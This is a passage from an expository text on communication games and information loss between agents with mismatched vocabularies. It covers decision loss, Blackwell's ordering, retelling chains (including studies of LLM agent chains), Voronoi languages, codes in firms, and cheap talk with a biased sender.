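Overlap is another measure of the mismatch. Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2023), in *Semantic Channel Equalizer*, treat the languages of two communicating devices as two partitions of one space. They measure what share of each sender category falls inside the corresponding receiver category. If {3,4} corresponds to "low", the shares are 1, 1/2 and 1, and their average is 5/6. This average is the same for all three ways of reporting, so it can't be used to choose between them.

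### Information loss and decision loss

Suppose the receiver has to guess whether the water is low or high, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It guesses correctly 5/6 of the time with any of the three reports. Silence carries nearly twice as much information as the coin toss, but the receiver's guesses are no more accurate on average.

If the receiver can inspect the river instead of guessing, for a net payoff of 0.8, it should do so whenever it is less than 80% sure of its best guess. When the sender is silent, the receiver has even odds, so it inspects. It guesses correctly the rest of the time, for an average payoff of 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.8), or 0.933. If the sender always calls {3,4} "low", the receiver is only 75% sure when it hears "low", so it always inspects then. Many of these trips are wasted on {1,2}, and the average payoff is (2/3 × 0.8) + 1/3, or 0.867. After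 a coin-toss report, the receiver is always 83% sure, so it never inspects.

| How the sender reports {3,4} | Bits about low or high | Payoff from guessing | Payoff if inspecting is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| Always "low" | 0.459 | 0.833 | 0.867 |
| "Low" or "high" by coin toss | 0.350 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| No report at any level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Inspection matters because it gives the receiver a reason to treat {3,4} differently from {1,2}. Without inspection, guessing "low" is best after {1,2} and as good as anything else after {3,4}, so using one word for both makes the receiver no worse off.

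If inspecting yielded 0.85, the coin-toss report would be worthless, because the receiver would inspect whichever word it heard. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives the general reason. When only finitely many acts are worth considering, each is best for a whole region of beliefs, and information that only moves the receiver's beliefs within a region can't improve its choice.

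The same reasoning applies when one agent's categories are finer than the other's. Suppose the sender knows the exact level, which is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, but may use only the receiver's words "low" and "high". These carry 1 bit. Common information and mutual information are both 1 bit too, so the receiver learns everything there is to know about its own categories. It still loses 1.585 bits about the level. Write *u*(*a*,*s*) for the payoff from act *a* in state *s*, and *B* for a category of the receiver. The decision loss is

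*L* = Σ *p*(*s*) max*ₐ* *u*(*a*,*s*) − Σ *p*(*B*) max*ₐ* E[*u*(*a*,*s*) | *B*],

where the first sum runs over states and the second over the receiver's categories. It is zero exactly when, within each category, some single act is best in every state that can occur. A walker who should wade at levels 1 to 3 and take the bridge at 4 to 6 loses nothing by not knowing the exact level.

The receiver's categories can help a bridge keeper even if they don't put the boundary where the keeper needs it. Suppose the bridge is dangerous only at level 6. Closing it needlessly carries a loss of 1, and leaving it open at level 6 carries a loss of 10. A keeper who knows the exact level loses nothing. A keeper who hears only "low" or "high" should close the bridge on hearing "high", which is unnecessary at levels 4 and 5, and loses 1/3 on average. A keeper who gets no report should close it every day, and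 loses 5/6 on average.

Bits measure decision loss for one kind of receiver, a forecaster. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Mutual information is valid because it equals the value of news to a receiver that announces probabilities for "low" and "high" and is paid the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. This receiver does best by announcing what it believes, and its average gain from a message is exactly the mutual information. Any change in belief calls for a different announcement, so every lost bit lowers its average payoff. Most people who ask about a river are choosing among only a few actions, so a lost bit may not change what they do.

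### Blackwell's ordering

Some reports are better than others for every receiver, whatever its payoffs. In *Comparison of Experiments*, David Blackwell (1951) calls one source of evidence more informative than another if, in any decision problem, it can match every result that the other makes possible. This holds whenever the second source is a garbling of the first, meaning that someone who sees only the first source's signal can reproduce the second by randomizing or discarding detail.

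Blackwell proved that this is the only way when there are two possible states. Others extended the result to any finite number of states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Silence on {3,4} is the best of the three reports in this strong sense, because a receiver can recreate either of the others by replacing silence with "low" or with the result of a coin toss. A receiver that knows what silence means therefore can't do worse with it than with either of the other reports.

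Always saying "low" and tossing a coin are not comparable in this way. Suppose a traveler gains 1 by fording the river when it is low, loses 4 by fording it when it is high, and gets 0 by staying put. Fording is worthwhile only if the river is more than 80% likely to be low. If the sender always calls {3,4} "low", the word is only 75% reliable, so the traveler never fords and the report is worth nothing. If the sender tosses a coin for {3,4}, "low" is 83% reliable, and the traveler fords half the time and gains 0.083 on average. The coin-toss report is therefore more useful to this traveler, although it carries 0.350 bits and the other carries 0.459. With inspection at 0.8, the order was reversed.

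QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a better report in Blackwell's ordering always carries at least as much mutual information, but that a report with more mutual information isn't necessarily better. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) found a more surprising case, in which a signal based only on coarse categories is better than one based on more detail.

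Their example has three states and two acts. States 0 and 1 each have probability 3/8, and state 2 has probability 1/4. The first act has a payoff of 1 in state 1, the second has a payoff of 1 in state 2, and all other payoffs are 0. The coarse signal does not distinguish state 0 from state 1. In either state, it shows 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise, and in state 2 it always shows 1. The detailed signal always shows 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 2. In state 1, it shows 1 with probability 2/3.

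The detailed signal carries about 0.66 bits about the state, and the coarse one only 0.31. Yet an agent who acts on the coarse signal earns 1/2 on average, while one who acts on the detailed signal earns 3/8. The detailed signal's extra information helps the agent identify state 0, where its act makes no difference. But the detailed signal is worse for telling apart states 1 and 2, which require different acts. A sender who tries to transmit as many bits as possible can therefore choose the less useful signal.

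Adding messages also brings diminishing returns. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) studies a sender who commits in advance to a way of reporting but has only *k* messages. It proves that one more message can raise the sender's payoff by at most 2/(*k* − 1) times what it is with *k*. A third message could therefore at most triple the payoff, and a twelfth could raise it by at most a fifth. The actual gain may be far smaller. If the sender by the river shares the receiver's payoff and inspection yields 0.8, the best code with two messages yields 0.867. Adding silence as a third message raises this to 0.933, an increase of about 8%.

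### Loss along a chain of agents

Information often reaches its user through several agents, each of whom retells what it heard in its own categories. Suppose a chain begins with a sender who has seen {1,2}, and each agent says only what it knows to be true. An agent with the receiver's vocabulary says "low", which covers {1,2,3}. The next agent has the sender's vocabulary and can say only "bottom or middle", which covers {1,2,3,4}. The next has to say "low or high", which rules nothing out. The retelling follows the same chain of overlapping categories that produces the common coarsening, so only the common information remains after any number of exact retellings, and here that is zero.

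Retelling by guesswork keeps more at first. Suppose each agent picks a word at random in proportion to how likely it is, given the word it just heard. An agent who hears "low" says "bottom" two times in three and "middle" once. An agent who hears "middle" tosses a coin between "low" and "high". If someone who knows the right word starts the chain, it fares as follows:

| Times through the other vocabulary and back | Final word is right | Bits about low or high |
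|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.350 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.148 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.064 |

The data-processing inequality guarantees only that the information never increases along such a chain. It is guaranteed to shrink geometrically if each agent relies only on the one before it and no step passes on more than a fixed fraction, less than one, of the information (Attard, 2026, *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems*). For a step that replaces either of two words with the other with probability δ, Polyanskiy and Wu give this fraction as (1 − 2δ)². Here δ is 1/6 for each trip through the other vocabulary and back, so at most 4/9 of the information remains after each trip.

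The condition for strict loss also links the two limits. Suppose a line joins each word an agent might hear to each word it might say in response. With finitely many words, the fraction is below one exactly when these lines connect all the words. They do for the river vocabularies but not for the labels of the two traffic cameras, so "light vehicle" could be preserved through any number of careful retellings, although "sedan" would eventually be lost.

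The agents by the river could avoid this decay by agreeing to use "bottom" for "low" and "top" for "high". No information about the original word would then be lost along the chain. But an agent would now say "bottom" when the level might be 3, so the words would no longer have their conventional meanings.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) finds the same decay in a model of AI agents that pass a yes-or-no judgment along a lossy chain. The excess of right over wrong judgments shrinks by a constant factor at each step, just as it shrinks by a factor of 2/3 on each trip in the river example. The model implies that a chain helps only if agents along it add evidence, for instance by looking something up.

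A loss that is harmless to the next agent can also hurt later. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare agents that tell each other only which act they prefer with agents that report probabilities. In their worked example, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob sees *b*₂. The probability that act 1 is right, rather than act 0, is

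1/2 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

If they exchange only preferred acts, Alice names the act that *b*₁ favors. Bob's evidence is never strong enough to change that choice, so he names the same act and she learns nothing about *b*₂. If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.7 or 0.3, which reveals *b*₁. Bob's reply reveals *b*₂, and Alice can then work out the full probability. The two methods lead to different acts in a quarter of cases. In those cases the probability is 0.45 or 0.55, so exchanging acts instead of probabilities lowers the chance of a right choice only from 72.5% to 70%.

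The advantage depends on the probabilities being accurate. When Shi and colleagues had language models solve mazes together, asking the models for probabilities was often no better than asking for a preferred move. Correcting the probabilities to match how often the moves were right consistently improved the results.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss along longer chains using 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. In each world, one agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, while a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models learned less in the chain, which after eight rounds had made about as much progress as the single agent had after four.

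The loss arose mainly because agents wrote each note from the previous one. When they could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes with the same 300-character limit recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest. For one model, the share of the rules stated in the notes rose from 24% to 47%. The length limit can't explain most of the loss, because each world's rules fit in 300 characters. The change of agent can't explain most of it either, because new agents that received the full history did as well as the single agent.

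The agents in each of these chains were copies of one model, so the experiment measures the information lost through repeated summarizing rather than through differences in categories. The remedy should still work when agents have different categories, because an agent that translates from the original record loses information in only one translation, however many agents came before it.

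## Equilibria when sender and receiver want the same outcome

The value of staying silent on {3,4} depended on a rule that both agents already knew. Usually they have no such rule, so each has to choose its strategy by guessing what the other will do.

If the sender and receiver always get the same payoff, the pair of strategies that maximizes this payoff is an equilibrium, because neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. There are usually worse equilibria too, such as babbling in the lantern game.

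### Many states and few words

People can see far more shades of red than they have words for. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, model this with a sender who observes a point *t* in a continuous space, such as the space of colors, and has *N* words. On hearing word *j*, the receiver guesses a point *i*ⱼ. Both agents know which words the sender has, and both suffer a loss ℓ that grows with the distance between *t* and the guess. If they use the words as well as possible, two conditions hold:

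*w*(*t*) = argminⱼ ‖*t* − *i*ⱼ‖

*i*ⱼ = argminᵢ E[ℓ(‖*t* − *i*‖) | *t* in *C*ⱼ]

Here *w*(*t*) is the sender's word for *t*, *C*ⱼ is the set of points that get word *j*, and "argmin" gives the option that minimizes the expression after it. Under the first condition, the sender uses the word whose interpretation is nearest to what it sees. Under the second, the receiver interprets each word as the best single estimate for the points that get it, which is their average if the loss is squared distance. The resulting division of the points is called a Voronoi tessellation, and it works like dividing a town by assigning each house to its nearest post office.

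Jäger and colleagues prove that the languages that meet both conditions and use every word are exactly the strict equilibria, in which either agent would do worse by changing its strategy. (They ignore points on a border, which the sender has no chance of observing.) A language with an unused word can't be strict, because the receiver could reinterpret that word without doing worse.

For a one-dimensional example, let the river's level be a number between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely, and let the loss be squared error. The sender has two words and switches between them at a boundary *K*. The receiver's best guesses are the averages on each side, *K*/2 and (1 + *K*)/2. The boundary must lie halfway between the guesses, so

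*K* = ½ [*K*/2 + (1 + *K*)/2] = 1/4 + *K*/2.

The only solution is *K* = 1/2, with guesses of 1/4 and 3/4. The average loss is 1/48 (about 0.021), compared with 1/12 (about 0.083) if the sender says nothing.

The same conditions apply to the six separate levels if the sender can now see the exact level. The receiver's own categories, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, form a strict equilibrium with guesses of 2 and 5. The categories {1,2} and {3,4,5,6} give guesses of 1.5 and 4.5. Level 3 is equally far from both guesses, so the sender has no reason to change its word there, and this is also an equilibrium, but not a strict one. Its average squared error is 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the receiver's own categories.

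The land seller's "low" for {1,2,3,6} fails the test. Buyers who knew his categories would guess 3 for "low" and 4.5 for "high", so a seller who wanted them to guess well would call level 6 "high". In a Voronoi language every category is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity follows from the assumption that both agents care about distance, so lacking it doesn't count against the ferryman's "closed" for {1,6}.

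Even a strict equilibrium can be a poor one. Suppose the sender observes a random point in a unit square and has two words. It can split the square down the middle, for an average squared error of 0.104, or along a diagonal, for 0.111. Both are strict equilibria. With the diagonal, neither agent can reduce the error alone, but they could reduce it together if the sender rotated the boundary a little and the receiver adjusted its guesses to match.

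Even when sender and receiver want exactly the same outcome, they can get stuck with a bad language that no small joint change improves. On a rectangle 1.2 units long and 1 unit wide, for example, the best boundary cuts the length in half and has an error of 0.113. A boundary that cuts the width in half has an error of 0.141, but every small adjustment to it increases the error. Jäger and colleagues calculate that this happens as long as the rectangle's length is less than about 1.22 times its width.

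### One code or several

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, leave distance out and count how many possibilities a word leaves open. A salesman learns what problem a client has and describes it to an engineer. Neither can learn more than *K* words. If a word covers *n* problems, the engineer has to work out which of them the client has, at a cost *d*(*n*) that rises with *n*. When word *k* comes up with probability *p*ₖ and covers *n*ₖ problems, the expected cost is

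*D* = Σ *p*ₖ *d*(*n*ₖ).

The best code uses narrow words for common problems and broad words for rare ones. Suppose there are three problems and two words, and the engineer pays 1 for each problem a word covers. If one problem arises 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the common problem should have its own word and the other two should share one. The average cost is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = 1.2. Jäger and colleagues find a similar pattern in simulated languages, which have sharp distinctions among frequent states and one word for large regions of rare ones.

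Suppose the engineer works with two salesmen who divide six equally common problems differently. One has a word for each of the groups {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}, and the other has a word for each of {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. The engineer has to learn five words but can use only two or three of them in any conversation. If everyone learned the same five words instead, such as words for {1,2}, {3}, {4}, {5} and {6}, the engineer would still have only five to learn. After hearing a word, the engineer would have an average of 1.33 possible problems to consider with either salesman, instead of 2 with the first and 3 with the second.

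Crémer and colleagues prove that if all three people can learn at most *K* words, the two salesmen should always use the same code, even if their clients have different problems. They concede the result is too strong to describe real organizations. If people could learn extra words with more effort, the salesmen would share some words and keep others for problems that only one of them often meets.

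Separate codes make more sense if each salesman has his own engineer. Suppose 80% of one pair's clients have problem 1, 80% of the other pair's have problem 3, and the other two problems are equally common in each case. With two words each and separate codes, the engineers check an average of 1.2 possibilities per client. If the pairs share a code, only one of the two common problems can have its own word, and the average rises to 1.55. But sharing lets an idle engineer help the other pair's clients. If solving a problem earns 1 and each possibility costs 0.4 to check, sharing lowers profit per client from 0.52 to 0.38, so the pairs should share a code only if cooperating lets them serve at least about 37% more clients.

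A translator lets the pairs cooperate and still keep their specialized words, but has to be paid. Crémer and colleagues show that if the translator is cheap enough, the best arrangement depends on how much it costs to check what an imprecise word refers to. When checking is cheap, the pairs should share a code. When it is more expensive, they should hire a translator, and when it is more expensive still, they should not cooperate.

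When people have to cooperate but haven't agreed on a code, the results can be disastrous. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues recount an investigation by Snook, who found that the Air Force used "aircraft" to include helicopters and Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore didn't think they were breaking the rules by flying there, and the fighter pilots didn't expect to meet American helicopters. The word "aircraft" was only part of the problem, since the two services also disagreed about the name for the no-fly area and the electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft.

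### When the best code is literally false

Crémer and colleagues assume that an organization can give its words whatever meanings it likes. Most speakers start with words that have conventional meanings, and using those words efficiently can require saying something false.

Suppose the sender by the river sees the exact water level, and only level 3 is dangerous. (Perhaps at that level the water barely covers some rocks, which are visible when it is lower and too deep to hit when it is higher.) The receiver is about to set out in a boat. Precautions reduce the payoff by 2, and an accident without them reduces it by 10.

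If the sender uses "low" and "high" literally, the chance of danger when it says "low" is one in three. Taking no precautions in that case would cost 10/3 on average, so the receiver takes precautions whenever it hears "low", and the average cost over all levels is 1. The sender could instead say "low" only at level 3 and "high" at every other level. The receiver would then take precautions only when it needs them, for an average cost of 0.33, but the sender would be calling levels 1 and 2 "high".

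| Code | Levels where the sender says something false | Levels where the receiver takes precautions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | None | None | 1.67 |
| "Low" at 1, 2 and 3, "high" at 4, 5 and 6 | None | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 |
| "Low" at 3, "high" elsewhere | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| "Low" at 3, silence elsewhere | None | 3 | 0.33 |

Literal use of the two words isn't an equilibrium, because a sender who sees level 1 and expects "low" to trigger needless precautions will say "high". The agents don't have to agree on this non-literal use in advance. In Blume's model, the sender's reasoning starts from a literal listener, who here takes precautions after "low" and none after "high". The sender's best reply is to say "low" only at level 3, and the receiver's best reply to that is to act as before, so the reasoning stops there.

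In Blume's model, a word's existing meaning is an action, and in that sense the sender is truthful. A sender who says "high" at level 1 correctly tells the receiver to do nothing special, and the word is false only as a description of the river. A literal listener therefore does the right thing at level 1 but believes that the water is at 4, 5 or 6. A listener who knows the code does the same thing without believing anything false. By Sobel's definitions, the sender lies to both listeners but deceives only the literal one.

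A code that is ideal for one decision can be unreliable for people facing a different one. The walker who can wade at levels 1 to 3, for example, will make a needless trip to the bridge after overhearing "high" at level 1.

The sender can avoid the falsehood by saying "low" at level 3 and staying silent otherwise. This works just as well for the receiver. Even one who infers nothing from silence will act correctly, because the expected cost of an accident without a message is 1.67, less than the cost of precautions. Efficiency and literal truth therefore conflict here only if the sender must say either "low" or "high". This fits Sobel's result that the same behavior always has a truthful version in a language with a word for every set of states. At level 1, the sender in the truthful version still withholds a true word that would have cost the receiver 2.

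But a receiver can take silence to mean "not level 3" only if it is sure that the sender would have said "low" at level 3. A sender that didn't know the word would have been silent at level 3 too.

### When the sender may lack a word

*Language Barriers* analyzes the case where the receiver is unsure which words the sender knows. The river's level is again a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The sender can always stay silent, and with probability *p* it also knows the word "high". The sender can use the word at any level, because it has no fixed meaning.

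A sender who knows the word says it above some cutoff θ. On hearing it, the receiver guesses *a*₁ = (1 + θ)/2. Silence is harder to interpret. With probability 1 − *p* the sender had no choice, and its average level is 1/2. With probability *p*θ the sender knew the word but the level was below the cutoff, and its average level is θ/2. The receiver's best guess is the weighted average:

*a*₀ = [(1 − *p*) · ½ + *p*θ · θ/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*θ].

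At the cutoff the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, so θ lies halfway between *a*₀ and *a*₁. Solving for θ gives

θ = (4*p* + √(9 − 8*p*) − 3) / (4*p*).

When the sender is equally likely to know the word or not, the cutoff is 0.618. The last column of the table shows what the average loss would be if the receiver knew whether the sender had the word:

| Chance that the sender knows "high" | Cutoff | Guess after silence | Guess after "high" | Average loss | Average loss if vocabulary were known |
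|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.659 | 0.488 | 0.829 | 0.0795 | 0.0771 |
| 50% | 0.618 | 0.427 | 0.809 | 0.0608 | 0.0521 |
| 90% | 0.539 | 0.309 | 0.770 | 0.0318 | 0.0271 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

At 50%, uncertainty about a single word raises the average loss by about 17%. The increase is about the same at 90%, because the receiver then treats most silences as informative and makes a larger mistake when the sender lacks the word.

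If the receiver knew that the sender had the word, the cutoff would be 1/2. Uncertainty raises the receiver's guess after silence, which makes silence a better choice for middling levels and moves the cutoff up. The higher cutoff reduces the average loss slightly. With a 50% chance that the sender knows the word, the average loss is 0.0608, compared with 0.0625 if the sender kept the cutoff at 1/2 and the receiver responded as well as it could.

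In this equilibrium, the sender may be silent because the river isn't high or because it doesn't know the word "high", and the receiver can't tell which. *Language Barriers* calls this distortion of indicative meaning, and says it occurs whenever learning the sender's vocabulary would make the receiver want to change its response to a message. In the 50% case, the receiver guesses 0.427 after silence. It would lower this to 0.309 if it learned that the sender knew "high", and raise it to 0.5 if it learned that the sender didn't. The paper gives the example of someone who says "dark red", which might be because the thing is dark red or because they don't know the word "maroon".

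Two agents with the same interests do better to leave silence ambiguous, because this keeps the word "high" informative. The sender could remove the ambiguity by saying "high" whenever it knows the word, whatever the level. But the receiver would then learn only whether the sender knows the word and nothing about the river, and the loss would go back up to 0.083.

*Language Barriers* proves that this holds generally when interests coincide. In the best equilibrium, each sender uses every word it has, and each leads to a different response. If a sender could have any combination of words, some indicative meaning must then be distorted.

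The reason is that a sender with an idle word can always put it to use with little loss to others. Suppose senders with other vocabularies already use the word, with total probability *P*, and the receiver's guess is the average of the levels at which they use it. The idle word must lead to the same guess as a word the sender does use, because otherwise it would be the best choice at some level. The sender can therefore switch to it for a few levels, with total probability *q*, without any immediate loss. Let the average of these levels be δ above the current guess. If the receiver now raises its guess by ε, the existing users lose ε²*P*, while the new user gains (2εδ − ε²)*q*. When ε is small, ε² is much smaller than ε, so the gain outweighs the loss. The agents are then better off, even though the word is more ambiguous.

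### When the receiver may misunderstand a word

The receiver may also be the one with the poorer vocabulary. Suppose the sender has three words, "low", "middle" and "high", but there is a probability *p* that the receiver can't tell "middle" from "high". The sender doesn't know whether it can. In the informative equilibrium that *Language Barriers* describes, the sender switches from "low" to "middle" at

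θ₁ = √(1 + 3*p*) / (2 + √(1 + 3*p*)),

and from "middle" to "high" halfway between θ₁ and 1. If the receiver certainly understands all three words, θ₁ is 1/3 and the three categories are equally wide. As the chance of confusion approaches 1, θ₁ rises toward 1/2.

At *p* = 1/2, θ₁ is 0.442. The receiver guesses 0.221 when it hears "low". When it hears "middle", it guesses 0.581 if it understands the word and 0.721 if it doesn't. A sender that sees a level of 0.42 prefers the certain error from "low" to the risk of a larger one from "middle". If it learned that the receiver understood "middle", it would say "middle" at this level and at any other above 0.401.

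*Language Barriers* calls this distortion of imperative meaning. The sender knows the receiver's strategy but not what action its word will produce, and it would sometimes choose another word if it knew.

The agents could again avoid the distortion, but again they would do worse. In another equilibrium, the sender uses the two confusable words for the lowest and highest thirds of the scale and the remaining word for the middle third. A receiver who understands all three words does very well. A receiver who can't tell the two confusable words apart guesses 1/2 whatever it hears, so the sender doesn't need to allow for its confusion. This equilibrium distorts no meanings, but at *p* = 1/2 its average loss is 0.046, compared with 0.016 in the equilibrium with distortion.

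A sender should always use every word it has if only its own vocabulary is in doubt, but a word that the receiver may misunderstand is not always worth using. In the paper's example there are four words, and the receiver almost always mistakes the fourth for one of the other three, with equal probability for each. Using the fourth word is then almost the same as picking one of the other three at random, and in the best equilibrium the sender never uses the fourth word.

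### What each agent knows about the other's knowledge

Even when both agents know which words the sender has, they may misuse those words if one agent is unsure whether the other knows this too. Blume and Board (2013), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, illustrate this with five equally likely situations. The sender has one word in the first situation and two in each of the others. The level is again between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error.

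| Situation | Words the sender has | Situations the sender considers possible | Situations the receiver considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4, 5 | 5 |

In situation 5 the receiver knows that the sender has both words, the sender knows that the receiver knows this, and the receiver knows that too. The ideal cutoff would be 1/2, but the sender uses 0.510 because it can't rule out situation 4. In situation 4 the receiver can't rule out situation 3, in situation 3 the sender can't rule out situation 2, and in situation 2 the receiver thinks the sender may have only one word. Aumann used chains of overlapping categories like this one to define common knowledge. In situations 2 and 3, which are closer to the source of the doubt, the cutoff is 0.549.

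More knowledge brings the cutoff closer to the ideal in this example, but it doesn't always help. Blume and Board imagine a customer in a hardware store who is equally likely to want a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information about saws. The clerk can respond in four ways, and both get the same payoff:

| Customer wants | Clerk shows a wide selection | Clerk shows both saws | Clerk shows the hacksaw | Clerk shows the bow saw |
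|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow saw | 7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Hacksaw | 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Information | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every customer can say "saw", and some can also say "bow saw". If both people knew that this customer could say both, and knew that they both knew it, and so on, the customer should say "bow saw" only to ask for a bow saw. The clerk would respond to "saw" by showing the hacksaw, and the average payoff would be 26/3, or about 8.67.

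But suppose most customers know only "saw". A clerk who isn't sure whether this customer knows more will show the wide selection on hearing "saw". A customer who knows "bow saw" and expects this does best to say "bow saw" when they want either kind of saw, so that the clerk brings both. The average payoff is then 25/3, or about 8.33.

Agents can keep using words in this second-best way at any finite level of knowledge about who knows what. Blume and Board assume that each further level is much less likely than the one before. An agent who can't tell two neighboring levels apart therefore plans for the lower one, where the other agent still uses words in the second-best way. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, so agents keep using words this way at all of them.

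The damage is nevertheless small on average when the agents have the same interests. Blume and Board prove that if the receiver's best guess about the sender's vocabulary is almost always right, the best equilibrium is almost as good as if the vocabulary were common knowledge. The sender can use its words as if everyone knew it had them, and the receiver can respond as if its best guess were correct, so they coordinate perfectly except when the guess is wrong. In the hardware store, the poor use of words at high levels of knowledge matters little because those levels are rare, and it allows the agents to do well in the common cases. The customer could begin by listing the words they know, but Blume and Board point out that talking takes time and that a large vocabulary would take many messages to describe.

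Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, asks when the agents can reach the best outcome in every case, rather than just a good outcome on average. This can be impossible even if both agents know that the sender has enough words to convey everything that matters.

A variation on the lantern example shows how. Suppose the sexton owns a red, a white and a blue flag, but one is always in the wash. Revere knows this, but doesn't know which two flags are available. Two flags are enough to distinguish land from sea, but Revere has to link each of the three flags to one of two defenses, so at least two flags must be linked to the same defense. If the sexton has only those two, he can't tell Revere which route the British have taken. If all three pairs of flags and both routes are equally likely, they can succeed at most five times in six.

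Spare words solve the problem. If the sexton owned four flags and had three available, the two men could assign two flags to land and two to sea, and he would always have at least one of each. Blume's general condition is that the sender must have many words compared with the number of positions the sender believes the receiver considers possible. A position is the words the sender has available and what the sender knows. With enough words, the agents can avoid using one word in conflicting ways in different positions. Weaker conditions suffice if the agents care only about their expected payoff before they learn which position they are in.

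These results describe the best equilibrium, but the agents may not reach it. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, observe that the usual ways of ruling out implausible equilibria don't rule out babbling, even between agents with identical interests. In *Meaning in Communication Games*, Blume describes a remedy proposed by Joseph Farrell. When interests coincide, a babbling sender could say in plain words what it has seen, and the receiver would have no reason to doubt it. This assumes that the receiver understands the words. Blume finds that if the sender has no idea how the receiver will interpret its words, even perfectly aligned interests don't make effective communication possible.

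An experiment suggests that much milder doubts can spoil communication. In *Fragile Meaning*, Blume, Noussair and Ye (2021) had people play a game in which sender and receiver agreed on the best action in every state, but the receiver couldn't be sure which messages the sender had available. Players would have earned the most by using the messages according to their stated meanings, but their behavior was closer to an equilibrium in which receivers ignore the messages. The effect was stronger when the action that receivers would take without any message was the best choice for a wider range of beliefs. A receiver with a good fallback action needs a lot of confidence in a message before acting on it, and doubts about the sender's vocabulary reduce that confidence.

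## Equilibria when their interests differ

A receiver may also doubt a message because of the sender's motives. Suppose a warden can see the river's exact level and reports it to campers. She wants them to be slightly more cautious than they would choose to be, so she would like their guess to be a little too high. If they believed any number she gave, she would overstate the level. If they lowered her numbers to correct for this, she would overstate it further. She therefore can't credibly report the exact level, although she and the campers want almost the same thing.

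### How conflict makes reports coarse

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this problem in 1982. In the best-known version of their game, the level *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver makes a guess *a*. The receiver's loss is (*a* − *t*)² and the sender's is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², where *b* is the sender's bias. Every equilibrium divides the scale into intervals, and the receiver learns only which interval contains *t*.

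The lengths of the intervals follow from what the sender does at a boundary *t*ᵢ. The receiver guesses the midpoint of the interval it hears about. A sender exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal guess, *t*ᵢ + *b*, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

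Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *n* intervals, the lowest has length [1 − 2*bn*(*n* − 1)]/*n*. This length must be positive, so *n* distinct messages are possible only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) < 1. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026) state the result in this form in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*.

If the warden's bias is 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so she can use at most three. The intervals then have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cutoffs at 0.133 and 0.467, and the campers guess 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. At the first cutoff the warden would like a guess of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300, so she is indifferent between the first two messages. The campers' average loss is 0.0159. Three equal intervals, which would be best if interests coincided, would reduce it to 0.0093.

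The conflict hurts the warden too. The campers' guesses are right on average after every message, so she never raises their average guess. Her average loss is theirs plus *b*², or 0.0184. If she could commit to reporting the exact level, her loss would be 0.0025.

When the river has six separate levels, a warden who wants the guess to be too high by at most half a level can report the exact level, because overstating it by a whole level would raise the guess more than she wants. If her bias is 0.7 of a level, she can use at most three messages (unless she randomizes), and they have to stand for {1}, {2,3} and {4,5,6}. She also can't use "low" and "high" in their conventional senses. At level 3 she would like a guess of 3.7, and "high" would produce a guess of 5, which is closer to that than the 2 that "low" would produce. The best she can do with those two words is to say "low" at levels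 1 and 2 and "high" at the rest, which is conventionally false at level 3.

### Telling conflict from coarse concepts

Someone who sees only that the warden uses three messages can't tell whether she is withholding the difference between level 2 and level 3 or never learned to distinguish them.

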